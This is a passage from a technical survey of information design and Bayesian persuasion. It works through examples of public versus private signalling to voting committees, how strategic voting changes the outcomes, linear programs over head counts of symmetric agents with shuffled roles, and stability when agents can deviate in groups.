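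Mixing the two repairs doesn't help. For each percentage point of probability that the principal moves from "all five" to "exactly three" in the good state, the chance of passing in the bad state falls by about a tenth of a point. Kerman and colleagues prove that the policy with one spare voter is optimal if sincere voting must also be an equilibrium and the rule is not unanimity. The table applies their formulas to the five voters.

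| Yes votes needed | Public policy | Private, voters judge by own signal | Private, sincere voting must also be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In every row before unanimity, each entry in the last column equals the entry one row down in the column to its left, because the principal has to recruit one more voter than the number of votes needed. If four votes are needed, the principal must recruit five voters, so a public policy is optimal even though nobody has a veto. The loss from recruiting the extra voter shrinks as the electorate grows. With 101 voters and a simple majority, the private policy is worth 0.894 if voters are assumed to vote sincerely and 0.883 if sincere voting must be an equilibrium.

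### Strategic voters can be easier to persuade

Obedience alone allows the proposal to pass with a probability higher than 0.675. If the principal always recommends yes to everybody, no vote is decisive, so nobody can gain by disobeying, and the proposal passes with probability 1. *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023), the published version of the article, calls this equilibrium unappealing, which is the reason for requiring sincere voting.

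One could instead exclude *weakly dominated* votes, which are never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. A voter who has learned nothing and thinks the proposal is probably bad could then no longer vote yes merely because her vote has no effect. But Bardhi and Guo show that this is not enough to stop the principal. A simplified version of their construction works for the five voters:

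- When the proposal is good, the principal recommends yes to all five with probability 0.99, and to a random three with probability 0.01.
- When the proposal is bad, it recommends yes to all five with probability 0.99, and to a random two with probability 0.01.

A voter who hears "yes" is pivotal only if exactly three voters heard it, which happens only when the proposal is good. A voter who hears "no" is pivotal only if exactly two others heard "yes", which happens only when the proposal is bad. So both strictly prefer to obey their recommendations. The proposal passes with probability 0.993, and the principal can bring this probability as close to 1 as it likes by making the exceptions rarer.

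A voter who hears "yes" under this policy thinks the proposal has barely more than a 30 percent chance of being good. She would vote no based on that belief alone, but she votes yes because the proposal is good in all the rare cases where her vote decides the outcome. Under the policy with groups of three, the same reasoning made her vote against a proposal that she thought had an even chance of being good.

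This trick doesn't work when the vote must be unanimous. A voter is pivotal only if all the others vote yes, so she decides as if she knew that everyone had been advised to vote yes. Bardhi and Guo prove that the best private policy would work just as well if the principal made its recommendations public.

#### Ruling out the trick

In the near-certain policy, a list with five yes recommendations is weaker evidence for the proposal than a list with three. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, exclude such policies by requiring that additional yes recommendations never weaken the evidence for the proposal. They also require that a voter who follows a yes recommendation is sometimes pivotal.

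If the principal treats the five identical voters alike, these conditions bring its payoff back to 0.6. When a list has exactly three yes recommendations, the proposal must be at least as likely to be good as bad, or the pivotal voters would refuse to vote yes. The same must then hold for lists with four or five yes recommendations. The principal could therefore make public every list that passes the proposal.

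Private messages still help if the voters have different thresholds. Suppose that three voters decide, two yes votes are enough, and the prior is again 0.3. Ana needs to believe that the proposal is good with probability at least 1/2, Ben needs 2/3 and Carla needs 3/4. A public policy has to convince Ben, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.3 ÷ (2/3) = 0.45. Ana would vote yes on weaker evidence, and the following private policy takes advantage of her lower threshold.

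| Who hears "yes" | Probability if good | Probability if bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 5/8 | 3/14 |
| Ben and Carla | 3/8 | 0 |
| Ana and Carla | 0 | 3/56 |
| Nobody | 0 | 41/56 |

Every voter who hears "yes" is pivotal and holds exactly the belief she needs to vote for the proposal. The proposal passes with probability 0.4875. When the proposal is good, the principal sometimes includes Carla instead of Ana, which makes Carla willing to join Ana occasionally when it is bad. Neither Ana nor Carla can tell from her own message which pair she belongs to. In the optimal policies that Chan and colleagues find, voters likewise belong to several possible majorities and don't know which one has formed.

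Any personal cost of voting yes, however small, makes the policy with groups of four fail, because a voter who knows that her vote can't matter will avoid the cost by not voting yes. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies voters whose costs differ. Private communication lets the principal exploit these differences, and voters with lower costs are more likely to vote for the proposal when it is the wrong choice. The proposal passes more often than under public communication, though not with certainty.

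### Separate draws from one mechanism

In Wang's model, the principal designs one test, which produces a favourable or an unfavourable result with probabilities that depend on the state. Under public persuasion, all voters see the result of a single run of the test. Under private persuasion, each voter sees the result of her own run. These results are independent given the state, so the principal can't choose which voters receive favourable results together.

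This makes it impossible to form groups of exactly three or four. If the test is always favourable when the proposal is good and favourable with probability 3/7 when it is bad, the number of favourable results in the bad state varies between zero and five, which is sometimes too few and sometimes more than the principal needs. If voters judge by their own signal, the proposal passes with probability 0.558, compared with 0.6 with public signals. Kerman and colleagues make the same comparison for a committee of three that needs two votes, and find that independent signals succeed 58 percent of the time, public signals 60 percent and correlated private signals 75 percent.

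Wang's result depends on voters being strategic as well as on signals being independent, because strategic voting removes an advantage that independent signals can otherwise have. If the five voters judged only by their own signals and only two yes votes were needed, independent signals would pass the proposal with probability 0.797, compared with 0.6 for public signals.

Under the rule that requires three votes, the five strategic voters would not all follow their results if the test were always favourable for a good proposal. If they did, a voter would be pivotal only when two of the others had seen unfavourable results, which would prove that the proposal was bad, so she would vote no. The principal's best equilibrium has three voters following their results and the other two always voting no.

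Each of the three voters is then pivotal only if both of the others saw favourable results, so a voter who sees a favourable result decides as if she had seen three. The principal can make the test favourable in the bad state with probability 0.754, the cube root of 3/7. All three results are then favourable in that state with probability 3/7, and the proposal passes with overall probability 0.6, the same as with public signals.

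The same test has a worse equilibrium, in which everybody votes no and the proposal never passes. A single favourable result raises a voter's belief only to 0.36, so a voter who expects the others to vote no will also vote no. Wang's conclusion that private persuasion is *weakly* worse covers both possibilities, since private persuasion can at best equal public persuasion and carries a risk of failure that public persuasion avoids.

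Wang also checks that the comparison doesn't depend on the number of tests. If the principal must run five tests and publish all the results, it can design each test to be favourable with probability 0.844 (the fifth root of 3/7) in the bad state. The voters approve only if all five results are favourable, so the proposal again passes with probability 0.6. A drug company that must run several trials therefore does at least as well by showing all the results to the whole committee as by showing each member a separate result.

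Later papers mostly describe the restriction correctly. The 2015 paper by Chan, Wang and colleagues attributes the advantage of public persuasion in Wang's earlier work to the independent signals. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) reverses the result, presenting public signals as worse for the principal.

### Voters who care about different facts

So far, all five voters have cared about the same fact, whether the proposal is good. Bardhi and Guo allow a project to be good for some voters and bad for others. If every combination of good and bad across voters is possible and approval doesn't require a unanimous vote, the principal can make approval arbitrarily close to certain. This holds even if each voter's recommendation is drawn independently, provided that the odds for each voter may depend on the whole combination.

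When the project benefits exactly as many voters as it needs to pass, the principal almost always recommends "yes" to those voters and "no" to the rest. Each voter who hears "yes" then reasons that if her vote is decisive, she probably benefits from the project.

The sender cannot guarantee approval if the evidence each voter sees may depend only on whether the project is good for her. All the voters are then strictly better off than under the less restricted policies. When the voters all care about the same fact, independently drawn signals amount to evidence of this restricted kind, which is why Wang's principal does so much worse with them.

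Disagreement can also make public persuasion useless. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) constructs an election with seven voters in which the principal's candidate always wins under the best private policy and never wins under any public one. An example with five voters shows how this can happen.

Suppose five neighbourhoods lie in a ring, and their representatives vote on building a park. The park would lie on the border between two adjacent neighbourhoods and benefit only those two. All five borders are equally likely, and only the principal knows which one it is. The proposal needs three yes votes to pass, and each representative votes yes if her neighbourhood benefits with probability at least 0.6.

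Any three neighbourhoods in the ring include two that are not adjacent. No location benefits both of these, so after a public message their chances of benefiting add up to at most 1. At least one of the two therefore votes no, and the park never gets three votes.

With private messages, the principal recommends yes to the two beneficiaries and to one of the other three at random. A representative who hears "yes" benefits with probability 2/3, so she votes yes, and the park always passes. There are always exactly three yes votes, so each one is decisive, and a strategic voter has no reason to revise this belief.

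The result depends on the threshold. If a probability of 0.5 were enough for a yes vote, the principal could announce that the park will lie on one side or the other of a particular neighbourhood. That neighbourhood would benefit for certain and each of its two neighbours with probability 0.5, so all three would vote yes. The principal could always make a truthful announcement of this kind, and different announcements would produce different majorities. *Persuading voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies this kind of public persuasion, in which the principal targets different winning coalitions with different messages.

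### Comparing the two modes fairly

A paper can find that public signals are better only if its model prevents the principal from privately sending every voter the same message. Wang's model does so by drawing each voter's private signal separately. That restriction is realistic for a company that has to run a separate trial for each expert, but not for a campaign that picks the recipients of each message from a database.

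The comparison must also use the same equilibrium rule for public and private signals. If the rule allows an equilibrium in which everybody votes yes regardless of the signals, the principal gets a payoff of 1 under either kind of signal, without giving any information. If the rule excludes weakly dominated votes, the payoff is 0.6 with public signals and approaches 1 with private ones. Comparing the private payoff from the first case with the public payoff from the second would mistake an effect of the equilibrium rule for an effect of privacy.

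According to *Social Media and Democracy*, most studies find that some voters are strategic but that a large majority usually are not. Kerman and Tenev also cite many experiments in which people vote sincerely. A principal facing a mixture of strategic and sincere voters should consider how well its policy works if it guesses wrong about how they reason. The table shows the probability that the proposal passes when there are five voters and three votes are needed.

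| Policy in the example | All five judge by their own signal | One is strategic, four are not | All five are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Private, groups of three | 0.8 | 0.5 | Not an equilibrium |
| Private, groups of four | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Private, near-certain | 0 | 0 | 0.993 |

A single strategic voter makes groups of three worse than a public announcement. She always votes no, so a bad proposal passes only when the group leaves her out, which happens two times in five. The near-certain policy instead fails with voters who judge by their own signal, because they see that the proposal is probably bad and reject it. The policy with groups of four gives up some of the possible gain in each case, but it beats the public policy whichever way these voters reason.

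## When head counts can stand in for full lists of recommendations

An action vector lists an action for every agent, which is more detail than many problems need. If payoffs depend only on how many agents of each kind take each action, the principal can plan with head counts and decide later who does what. This works directly with public policies. With private policies, the principal also has to shuffle the roles among the agents and check obedience after the shuffle.

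Shaki and colleagues sort agents into *types*. Agents of one type share a payoff function, and neither the principal nor any other agent cares which of them takes an action, only how many do. Agents of the same type still choose separately and may take different actions. The principal knows every agent's type. This section assumes that agents deviate one at a time.

An *action profile* is a head count of how many agents of each type take each action in an action vector. Take a drug regulator's committee with two senior and three junior members. Suppose the first senior votes to reject, the second votes to accept, and the juniors vote accept, reject and accept. In this profile, one senior and two juniors accept, while one senior and one junior reject. Six vectors share this profile, because either senior and any two juniors could be the ones who accept. A *representative action vector* is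 the one vector chosen to stand for all six. Any of them can be chosen, such as the first in alphabetical order.

With n agents of one type and three actions, there are (n + 2)(n + 1) ÷ 2 profiles of head counts. For twenty agents, that is 231 profiles, compared with 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, vectors of recommendations. If the twenty agents form two types of ten, there are 66 × 66 = 4,356 profiles. If every agent is its own type, each profile corresponds to exactly one vector, so using head counts doesn't reduce the number of cases.

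### Why representatives suffice for public policies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are of the same type, and the app sometimes announces "Ben takes the bridge, Ana and Carla take the ring road". Now suppose it instead announces "Ana takes the bridge, Ben and Carla take the ring road" on those occasions. The three drivers share a belief about the roadworks, so Ana now has the belief that Ben had, the same recommended route and the same number of other drivers on each road. Ben was willing to obey, so Ana is too. Ben is now in Ana's old position, so he is willing to obey as well, and nothing changes for Carla.

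The app may already have been announcing Ana's name on other mornings, when roadworks had a different probability. The two announcements now merge into one, and the belief after it is a weighted average of the two old beliefs. An agent's expected gain from obeying is linear in its belief, so if the gain was non-negative at both old beliefs, it is also non-negative at their average. Suppose driving alone over the bridge beats the ring road by 1 on a clear morning and loses to it by 1 when there are roadworks. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for a clear morning give expected gains of 0.6 and 0.2. If the two announcements were equally frequent, the merged probability is 0.7 and the expected gain is 0.4.

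Using one vector per profile does not change the principal's payoff, because that payoff depends only on the profile and the state, and the replacement preserves their joint distribution. Individual agents may do worse, however. In the game of chicken, choosing a single vector for "one driver swerves" gives the same driver 7 every time and the other driver 2. A principal that wants to avoid this can publicly rotate which agent gets which recommendation without lowering its own payoff.

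The public program then needs one unknown for each profile and state. It has one obedience inequality for each combination of a profile, a type, an action that somebody takes in the profile, and an alternative action. With twenty agents of one type and three actions, there are 231 unknowns per state and 1,260 inequalities.

### Semi-private policies: the notes move with the roles

Under a semi-private policy, the private notes may give the drivers different beliefs, so the argument from a common belief no longer applies. If Ben's note made him confident that the bridge was clear, Ana, having read a different note, may be unwilling to take his place.

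Shaki and colleagues solve this by moving the notes along with the roles. When the old policy would publish Ben's name for the bridge, the new policy publishes Ana's name and sends her Ben's note. The new policy also adds the old list to the note, so Ana knows whose part she is playing and in which list. Let a be the old list, ā its representative, and π(i) the agent whose part agent i takes over. In every state, the probability that agent i sees ā publicly and (a, x) privately equals the probability that agent π(i) saw a publicly and x privately under the old policy. By Bayes' rule, agent i has the same belief that agent π(i) had, and obeys for the same reason.

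As long as agents deviate one at a time, however, the notes do not raise the principal's payoff. For a given published list, summing a driver's obedience inequalities over all the notes she might receive with it gives her inequality for the list with no note. If she obeys after every note, she also obeys without one, so the principal can drop the notes and publish only the list. The best semi-private policy therefore gives the principal the same payoff as the best public policy that recommends definite actions.

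### Why a private policy cannot use one vector per profile

Under a private policy, fixing one vector per profile changes what each recommendation reveals. In the earlier example with three drivers, the app picks at random who takes the bridge: two drivers on clear mornings and one when there are roadworks. If it instead always fills the bridge in alphabetical order, Ana hears "bridge" every morning and learns nothing from it. Ben hears it only on clear mornings, so he can work out from his recommendation whether there are roadworks.

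In the mismatching game, the same change makes the policy fail. Each agent wants to differ from the other, and the principal wants both to play a1. Suppose (a2, a1) represents the case where the agents take different actions. The first agent then receives the recommendation a1 only when the second agent does too. It knows this, so it switches to a2. The principal can therefore never recommend a1 to both agents, and its payoff falls from 1/3 to 0. If (a1, a2) is the representative instead, the second agent switches for the same reason.

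Moving all the probability of (a1, a2) onto (a2, a1) gives the second agent more reason to obey than it needs and leaves the first with none.

Shaki and colleagues state the result as a proposition about representation: there need not be any optimal private policy that uses only representative vectors.

### Shuffling the roles

A *lottery policy* fixes this. The principal draws a vector of recommendations as before, shuffles them uniformly at random among agents of the same type, along with any private notes attached to them, and then sends each agent its recommendation. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 are of one type and agent 3 is of another, and that a policy recommends (a1, a2, a3) with probability 0.4. The lottery policy splits that probability equally between (a1, a2, a3) and (a2, a1, a3), giving 0.2 to each. Agent 3's recommendation stays the same because no other agent has its type.

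Shuffling an obedient policy does not lower the principal's payoff, just as treating the two firms alike in the investment game did not lower the government's. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) makes this argument for any number of identical players and no hidden state: a mixture of renamed copies of the best correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, with the same total payoff. The same reasoning works with types and hidden states if agents swap names only with others of their type.

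This also explains why head counts can still stand in for full lists when an optimal policy treats identical agents differently. In the example with two drivers and three roads, Zhou and colleagues note that the app can choose at random which driver to leave uninformed.

Shuffling can also turn a policy that some agent would disobey into one that every agent obeys. In the mismatching game, put probability 2/3 on (a2, a1) and 1/3 on (a1, a1). Without a shuffle, the first agent's inequality for a1 comes to −1/3, so the first agent disobeys, while the second agent's comes to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. After the shuffle, both agents face the average of the two inequalities, which is zero, so both are willing to obey. The shuffled policy puts probability 1/3 on each of (a1, a1), (a1, a2) and (a2, a1), and it is the optimal policy.

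So the program must impose obedience on the shuffled policy. Imposing it on the representative policy before the shuffle would rule out this solution, and the program would return 0. Shaki and colleagues accordingly prove that some policy on representative vectors becomes optimal once shuffled, without requiring it to be obedient beforehand.

The agents must not learn which role they have drawn. At one step in their appendix, Shaki and colleagues include the role in each agent's private note. That does no harm if the policy was already obedient, but here it would bring the failure back, because an agent who knows that it has the first role and hears a1 can again infer that both have heard a1. For the same reason, the principal must reshuffle the roles for every draw. If an app assigned roles in January and kept them all year, its drivers would soon learn theirs.

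### The program in head counts

Once the principal shuffles, it no longer matters which vector represents a profile. The unknowns are the probabilities x(ρ | ω) of each profile ρ in each state ω. The principal maximises

Σ μ(ω) · x(ρ | ω) · v(ρ, ω),

where v is its payoff and the sum runs over all states and profiles. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state.

For obedience, consider an agent of type T that hears action a. Let n_T be the number of agents of its type, and ρ(T, a) the number of them who take a in profile ρ. Because the shuffle is uniform, the agent hears a with probability ρ(T, a) ÷ n_T when the profile is ρ. Let g_T(ρ, a, b, ω) be its gain from playing a instead of b when all the others play their part in ρ. (If it plays b, one agent of type T moves from a to b in the head count.) The inequality for a against b is

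Σ μ(ω) · x(ρ | ω) · [ρ(T, a) ÷ n_T] · g_T(ρ, a, b, ω) ≥ 0.

Each profile is thus weighted by the share of agents of the type who take the action. This weight is part of the agent's inference because hearing a is evidence for profiles in which many agents hear a. In the example with three drivers, the weights for "bridge" are 2/3 on clear mornings and 1/3 on mornings with roadworks, so Ana believes with probability 2/3 that the morning is clear, as found earlier.

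For twenty agents of one type with three actions, the program has 231 unknowns per state and only six obedience inequalities. A linear program that has an optimal solution has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints. With two states, an optimal policy therefore exists with at most eight of the 462 unknowns positive, so it is short to write down.

The mismatching game has three profiles. Let r be the probability that both agents hear a1, s the probability that they hear different actions, and z the probability that both hear a2.

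| Profile | Share hearing a1 | Gain from playing a1 after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Both a1 | 1 | −1 |
| One of each | 1/2 | +1 |
| Both a2 | 0 | – |

The inequality for a1 is s/2 − r ≥ 0, and the one for a2 is s/2 − z ≥ 0. The principal sets z to zero and s to 2r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, r is 1/3.

#### A committee with two types

Shaki and colleagues give payoffs for the drug committee but do not solve it. The drug is safe with probability 0.25. Each senior has two votes and each junior one, so the drug needs four of seven votes. The company gets 2 if a safe drug passes, 1 if an unsafe drug passes, and 0 otherwise. Members get 0 if the drug fails, and the following if it passes:

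| Own vote | Senior, safe drug | Senior, unsafe drug | Junior, safe drug | Junior, unsafe drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Reject | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

There are 32 vectors but only 12 profiles, and the head-count program is small enough to solve by hand. If the drug is safe, the company recommends acceptance to everybody. If it is unsafe, the company does the following:

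| Who hears "accept" | Probability if unsafe |
|---|---|
| One senior and two juniors | 11/27 |
| Both seniors and two juniors | 1/18 |
| Nobody | 29/54 |

The inequality for a senior who hears "accept" has three terms. If the drug is safe, it passes whatever she does, and voting for it raises her payoff by 2, which contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the drug is unsafe and she is the only senior in favour, her vote is decisive and lowers her payoff by 3. When only one senior is in favour, she is that senior half the time, so this term is 0.75 × 11/27 × 1/2 × (−3) = −0.458. If the drug is unsafe and both seniors are in favour, her vote changes only her own record and lowers her payoff by 1, which contributes −0.042. The three terms sum to exactly zero, as do the terms in the juniors' inequality for "accept". Members who hear "reject" have no reason to disobey.

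The company's expected payoff is 0.847. The best public policy that recommends definite votes gives it only 0.65, because under a public policy the juniors vote for the drug only if they believe it is safe with probability at least 5/8. The company must vary which senior it asks. If it always asked the same one, the weight of 1/2 would become 1, her inequality would fail with a value of −0.458, and she would refuse.

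### Very large groups

In a large enough group, one agent's choice barely changes the head count, so the principal can work with the share of agents taking each action. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, define a version of Bayes correlated equilibrium for populations in which each agent is negligible. It assigns to each state a probability distribution over the shares of each population taking each action. The obedience condition for an action weights each outcome by the share of the population told to take that action. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) uses the same concept for a single population.

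Koessler and colleagues use a known example about a tapas bar that is most pleasant when half full. Staying at home costs 1. If a fraction y of the town goes to the bar, going costs 2 − 4y when y is below one half and 4y − 2 when it is above. Without a mediator, there are three equilibria, in which nobody, a quarter of the town or three quarters of the town goes. The average cost is 1 in each.

A mediator can cut this to 2/3. With probability 1/3 it tells everybody to stay at home, and with probability 2/3 it sends a random half of the town to the bar. Someone told to stay at home must multiply the probability of each case by the chance of being told so in that case. This gives 1/3 × 1 for the empty bar and 2/3 × 1/2 for the half-full one, so the two are equally likely. Going out would cost 2 if the bar is empty and 0 if it is half full, which averages to 1, the same as staying in. If we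 ignored the chance of being told to stay at home, the half-full bar would seem twice as likely as the empty one, and we would wrongly conclude that everyone told to stay at home would go out.

For a finite group, Koessler and colleagues round the shares to whole numbers and pick the recipients uniformly within each population. An agent may then gain slightly from disobeying, but any such gain shrinks toward zero as the group grows. They also show that the bar differs from ordinary congestion, where more users always mean higher costs. In ordinary congestion, private recommendations to a very large crowd don't reduce costs if everyone already knows the state.

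### Keeping head counts when agents differ

Some agents have different payoffs but affect everyone else equally. For example, Ana may be in more of a hurry than Ben, but each takes up the same space on the bridge. Head counts remain useful, but the principal can no longer shuffle recommendations between Ana and Ben.

*Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) handles this case without a hidden state. Its unknowns are, for each agent, the joint probabilities that the agent is told to take a given action and that a given head count results. Each agent then has its own obedience inequality, which uses that agent's payoffs.

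These unknowns need extra conditions to keep the agents' beliefs compatible. For example, two agents might each be certain to play action 1 while the other plays action 2. Each belief is possible alone, but no list of recommendations fits both. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden therefore require that all agents agree on the probability of each head count, and that, given a head count, the agents' chances of being told to take an action add up to the number of agents the head count assigns to it. They prove that these conditions are enough, because the principal can draw a head count first and then find a lottery over assignments that gives every agent the right chances.

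Zhou and colleagues extend the method to hidden states and to drivers who cannot all use the same roads. With twenty agents and three actions, the extension requires up to 12,600 unknowns per state instead of 231. It also fails if agents differ in how much they affect others, as the seniors do with their two votes. Such agents need separate types.

### What the polynomial-time result covers

Shaki and colleagues prove that the best public, semi-private and private policies all take polynomial time to compute if the number of types, the number of actions and the number of agents who can deviate together are fixed. The total number of agents and the number of states can grow.

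This does not contradict the hardness of public persuasion with many states. In Dughmi and Xu's network construction, every agent gains in a different state, so there are as many types as agents. The limit on actions also matters, since Zhou and colleagues' hardness result for public policies with many roads holds even when all drivers are identical.

For head counts to be useful, the numbers of types and actions must be small as well as fixed. A hundred agents of one type have 5,151 possible head-count profiles with three actions and about 4.3 trillion with ten. If the hundred agents are split into five types of twenty, there are about 660 billion profiles with three actions.

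Symmetry can affect how hard the best policy is to compute even under a weaker kind of obedience, in which an agent decides whether to follow its recommendations before it hears one. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games*, show that computing the best such policy takes polynomial time when players are symmetric and their costs rise linearly with traffic. With asymmetric players, the problem is NP-hard even without a hidden state.

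### Signs that the head counts are wrong

Grouping agents who are only roughly alike into one type can produce recommendations that some of them disobey, or a worse result for the principal than it could have achieved. In the earlier product example, the product is good half the time. Ana adopts it if she believes it is good with probability at least 0.6, and Ben needs at least 0.75. If the principal gives both of them Ana's payoffs, the program's solution has 1.667 expected adopters, but Ben refuses, so the true figure is 0.833. If it gives both of them Ben's payoffs, both obey, but the principal gets 1.333 expected adopters instead of the possible 1.5. Before merging two agents, the principal should check that each would obey under its own payoffs and that neither has private information that the other lacks.

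A principal that cares who does what also cannot use a common type, even if the agents are alike. Suppose the principal in the mismatching game wants the first agent to play a1 and the second to play a2. Announcing this list produces that outcome every time, but shuffling it first does so only half the time. Putting the agents in separate types avoids this, because the shuffle then leaves each agent's recommendation unchanged.

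The hardest mistake to notice occurs when a solver fixes one vector of recommendations per profile without reporting it. The resulting policy is valid but worse than it should be, and secrecy may appear to have no value. One check is to reorder the agents within a type. If this swaps their chances of being recommended each action, the solver has not shuffled the recommendations among them. Another check is to run the solver on the mismatching game, where different errors give different answers.

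| Principal's payoff in the mismatching game | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | The program is correct |
| 1/2 | The obedience inequalities lack the share weights |
| 1/4 | The program draws each agent's recommendation independently |
| 0 | The program fixes one vector per profile, or imposes obedience before the shuffle |

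## When agents can deviate together

Obedience only ensures that no agent gains by disobeying alone, but some agents can also disobey as a group. Three members of a committee of five, for example, can defeat a proposal that none of them could stop alone.

### Stability against groups

Shaki and colleagues add a number d to the model, the largest number of agents who can deviate together. A message is *stable* if no group of up to d agents can switch to actions that make every member strictly better off in expectation while everyone outside the group obeys. Each member evaluates the switch using the belief it forms from its own message. Members cannot pay each other, and they share no information after receiving their messages. A policy is stable if all its possible messages are stable. When d = 1, stability is the same as obedience.

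A single member who wouldn't gain is enough to stop a deviation. Such a member is an *objector*, even if it is merely indifferent.

Sometimes no stable policy exists, as in the prisoners' dilemma. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both are told to defect, they gain by cooperating together. If either is told to cooperate, that player gains by defecting alone.

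Group deviations can eliminate the gain from secrecy. In the mismatching game, the best private policy recommends (a1, a2), (a2, a1) and (a1, a1) with probability 1/3 each. An agent that hears a1 expects 1/2 from obeying. When both agents hear a1, they can agree to play (a1, a2) instead, which gives each of them 1 for certain. No private message can prevent this, because an agent that might be facing (a1, a1) always expects less than 1 from obeying. With d = 2, the principal's payoff falls from 1/3 to 0, the same as under a public policy.

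In other games, keeping recommendations private prevents groups from gaining by deviating. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) describes a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two players each win a penny from the third. Otherwise, the first two each lose a penny to the third. No public list of choices is stable when pairs can deviate, because either the third player wants to break a match or the first two can create one. If a mediator instead tosses one coin to choose a face for both of the first two players, tosses another for the third, and tells each player only their own face, no player or group can gain by deviating.

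A private policy can still always do at least as well as a public one, but the earlier argument no longer works, because an agent who can't see the others' recommendations may join a group deviation that it would have rejected after seeing the full list. The principal can instead send the complete public message to every agent privately, which gives them the same beliefs as under the public policy.

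### Why a recommendation is not enough

Shaki and colleagues show with a small example that the ordinary revelation principle fails when d is above 1. Two agents each choose a1, a2 or a3, and two states are equally likely. The principal gets 1 if both agents play a1 and 0 otherwise. The agents get the following:

| Actions | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both play a1 | 1 each | 1 each |
| One plays a2, the other a3 | 0 for a2, 10 for a3 | 10 for a2, 0 for a3 |
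| Anything else | −1 each | −1 each |

An agent that leaves a1 alone gets −1, so only a joint move to a2 and a3 can tempt the agents.

Suppose the principal reveals the state and recommends a1 to both agents. In state 1, the agent who would play a2 in a joint deviation objects, because that agent's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. In state 2, the agent who would play a3 objects. Both agents therefore play a1, and the principal always gets 1.

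Now suppose the principal recommends a1 to both agents in every state and tells them nothing else. The recommendation carries no information, so the agents keep their prior. Each expects 5 from the joint move and 1 from obeying, so they deviate, whether the recommendation is public or private.

With recommendations alone, the principal can get at most 5/9. It recommends a1 to both agents whenever the state is 1, and with probability 1/9 when the state is 2. The agents are then 90 percent sure of state 1, which is just enough for the agent who would play a2 in a joint deviation to object to it. The rest of the time, the principal recommends a2 to one agent and a3 to the other, which is stable in state 2.

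The relabelling argument fails because the beliefs that keep the agents on a1 don't form a *convex* set, meaning one that contains every average of its members. Let p be the agents' common belief in state 1. The agent that would play a2 expects 10(1 − p) from the joint move, and the one that would play a3 expects 10p. An agent objects only if it expects at most 1, so somebody objects only if p is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The beliefs 0 and 1 both keep the agents on a1, but their average of 1/2 doesn't.

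When agents deviate one at a time, every agent's inequality must hold, and the beliefs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set. The principal can therefore merge any messages that recommend the same list of actions. When agents can deviate as a group, one member's objection is enough to block the deviation, but the member who objects may differ from message to message. If the principal merges those messages, there may be no member who objects.

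Moreno and Wooders report an earlier sign of this problem in a 1996 article by Ray, who studied deviating groups that must keep using the mediator's original messages to coordinate. He found that some equilibria that survive such deviations require messages other than recommended actions.

### When a majority can act together

Private notes can help once groups can deviate, as in the earlier example with five voters, where a proposal is good with probability 0.3 and needs three yes votes. Always recommending yes to everybody still guarantees that the proposal passes if voters deviate only alone or in pairs, because two voters cannot change the result.

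Three voters can change the result. They think the proposal is bad with probability 0.7, so all of them gain by switching to no. With d = 3 or more, a public policy can therefore pass the proposal only when the voters think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. This lowers the probability of passing to 0.6.

A semi-private policy does better. The principal publicly recommends yes to everybody whenever the proposal is good, and with probability 5/7 when it is bad. Otherwise it publicly recommends no. When it recommends yes, it also sends each voter a private note. If the proposal is good, all five notes are favourable. If it is bad, three voters chosen at random receive a favourable note and the other two an unfavourable one.

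The probabilities are the same as in the earlier policy with random groups of three, so a voter with a favourable note believes there is a 1/2 probability that the proposal is good and gains nothing by defeating it. The two voters with unfavourable notes know that the proposal is bad, but they need a third voter to defeat it, and none of the others will agree to do so. The proposal again passes with probability 0.8.

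No policy can do better when three voters can deviate together. Whenever a bad proposal passes, at least three voters must object to defeating it. Each voter can object to defeating a bad proposal with total probability at most 0.3, since her message must be at least as likely to accompany a good proposal that passes. These probabilities sum to at most 1.5 across the five voters. Because at least three voters must object each time, a bad proposal can pass with total probability at most 1.5/3 = 0.5.

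| Voters who can deviate together | Best public policy | Best semi-private or private policy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The figures for larger groups match those for voters who judge by their own signal. They also show that notes can be valuable under a semi-private policy, which is impossible when agents deviate one at a time.

### What the definition leaves out

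The example with three actions depends on the ban on side payments. The joint move gives the two agents a total of 10 in either state, compared with 2 if they obey. If they could pay each other, the winner would compensate the loser, and no policy could keep them on a1.

The definition also assumes that groups form only after the messages arrive. Before the principal reveals the state, both agents would agree to play a2 and a3 whatever state is announced, since each expects 5. Once they know the state, the loser gets 0 but would get −1 by backing out alone, so the agreement holds. Moreno and Wooders study such advance agreements by imagining that players forward their unopened recommendations to a new mediator, who reads them and issues new ones.

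Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, compare joint deviations agreed before players receive their recommendations with those agreed after. Suppose a policy gives one of two players 3 and the other 0, with each equally likely to get the 3. Beforehand, both would rather switch to an outcome that gives each of them 2. Afterwards, the player due to get 3 refuses to switch. But waiting can also make deviations easier, because players may accept a policy that is good on average and then deviate when it recommends a bad outcome.

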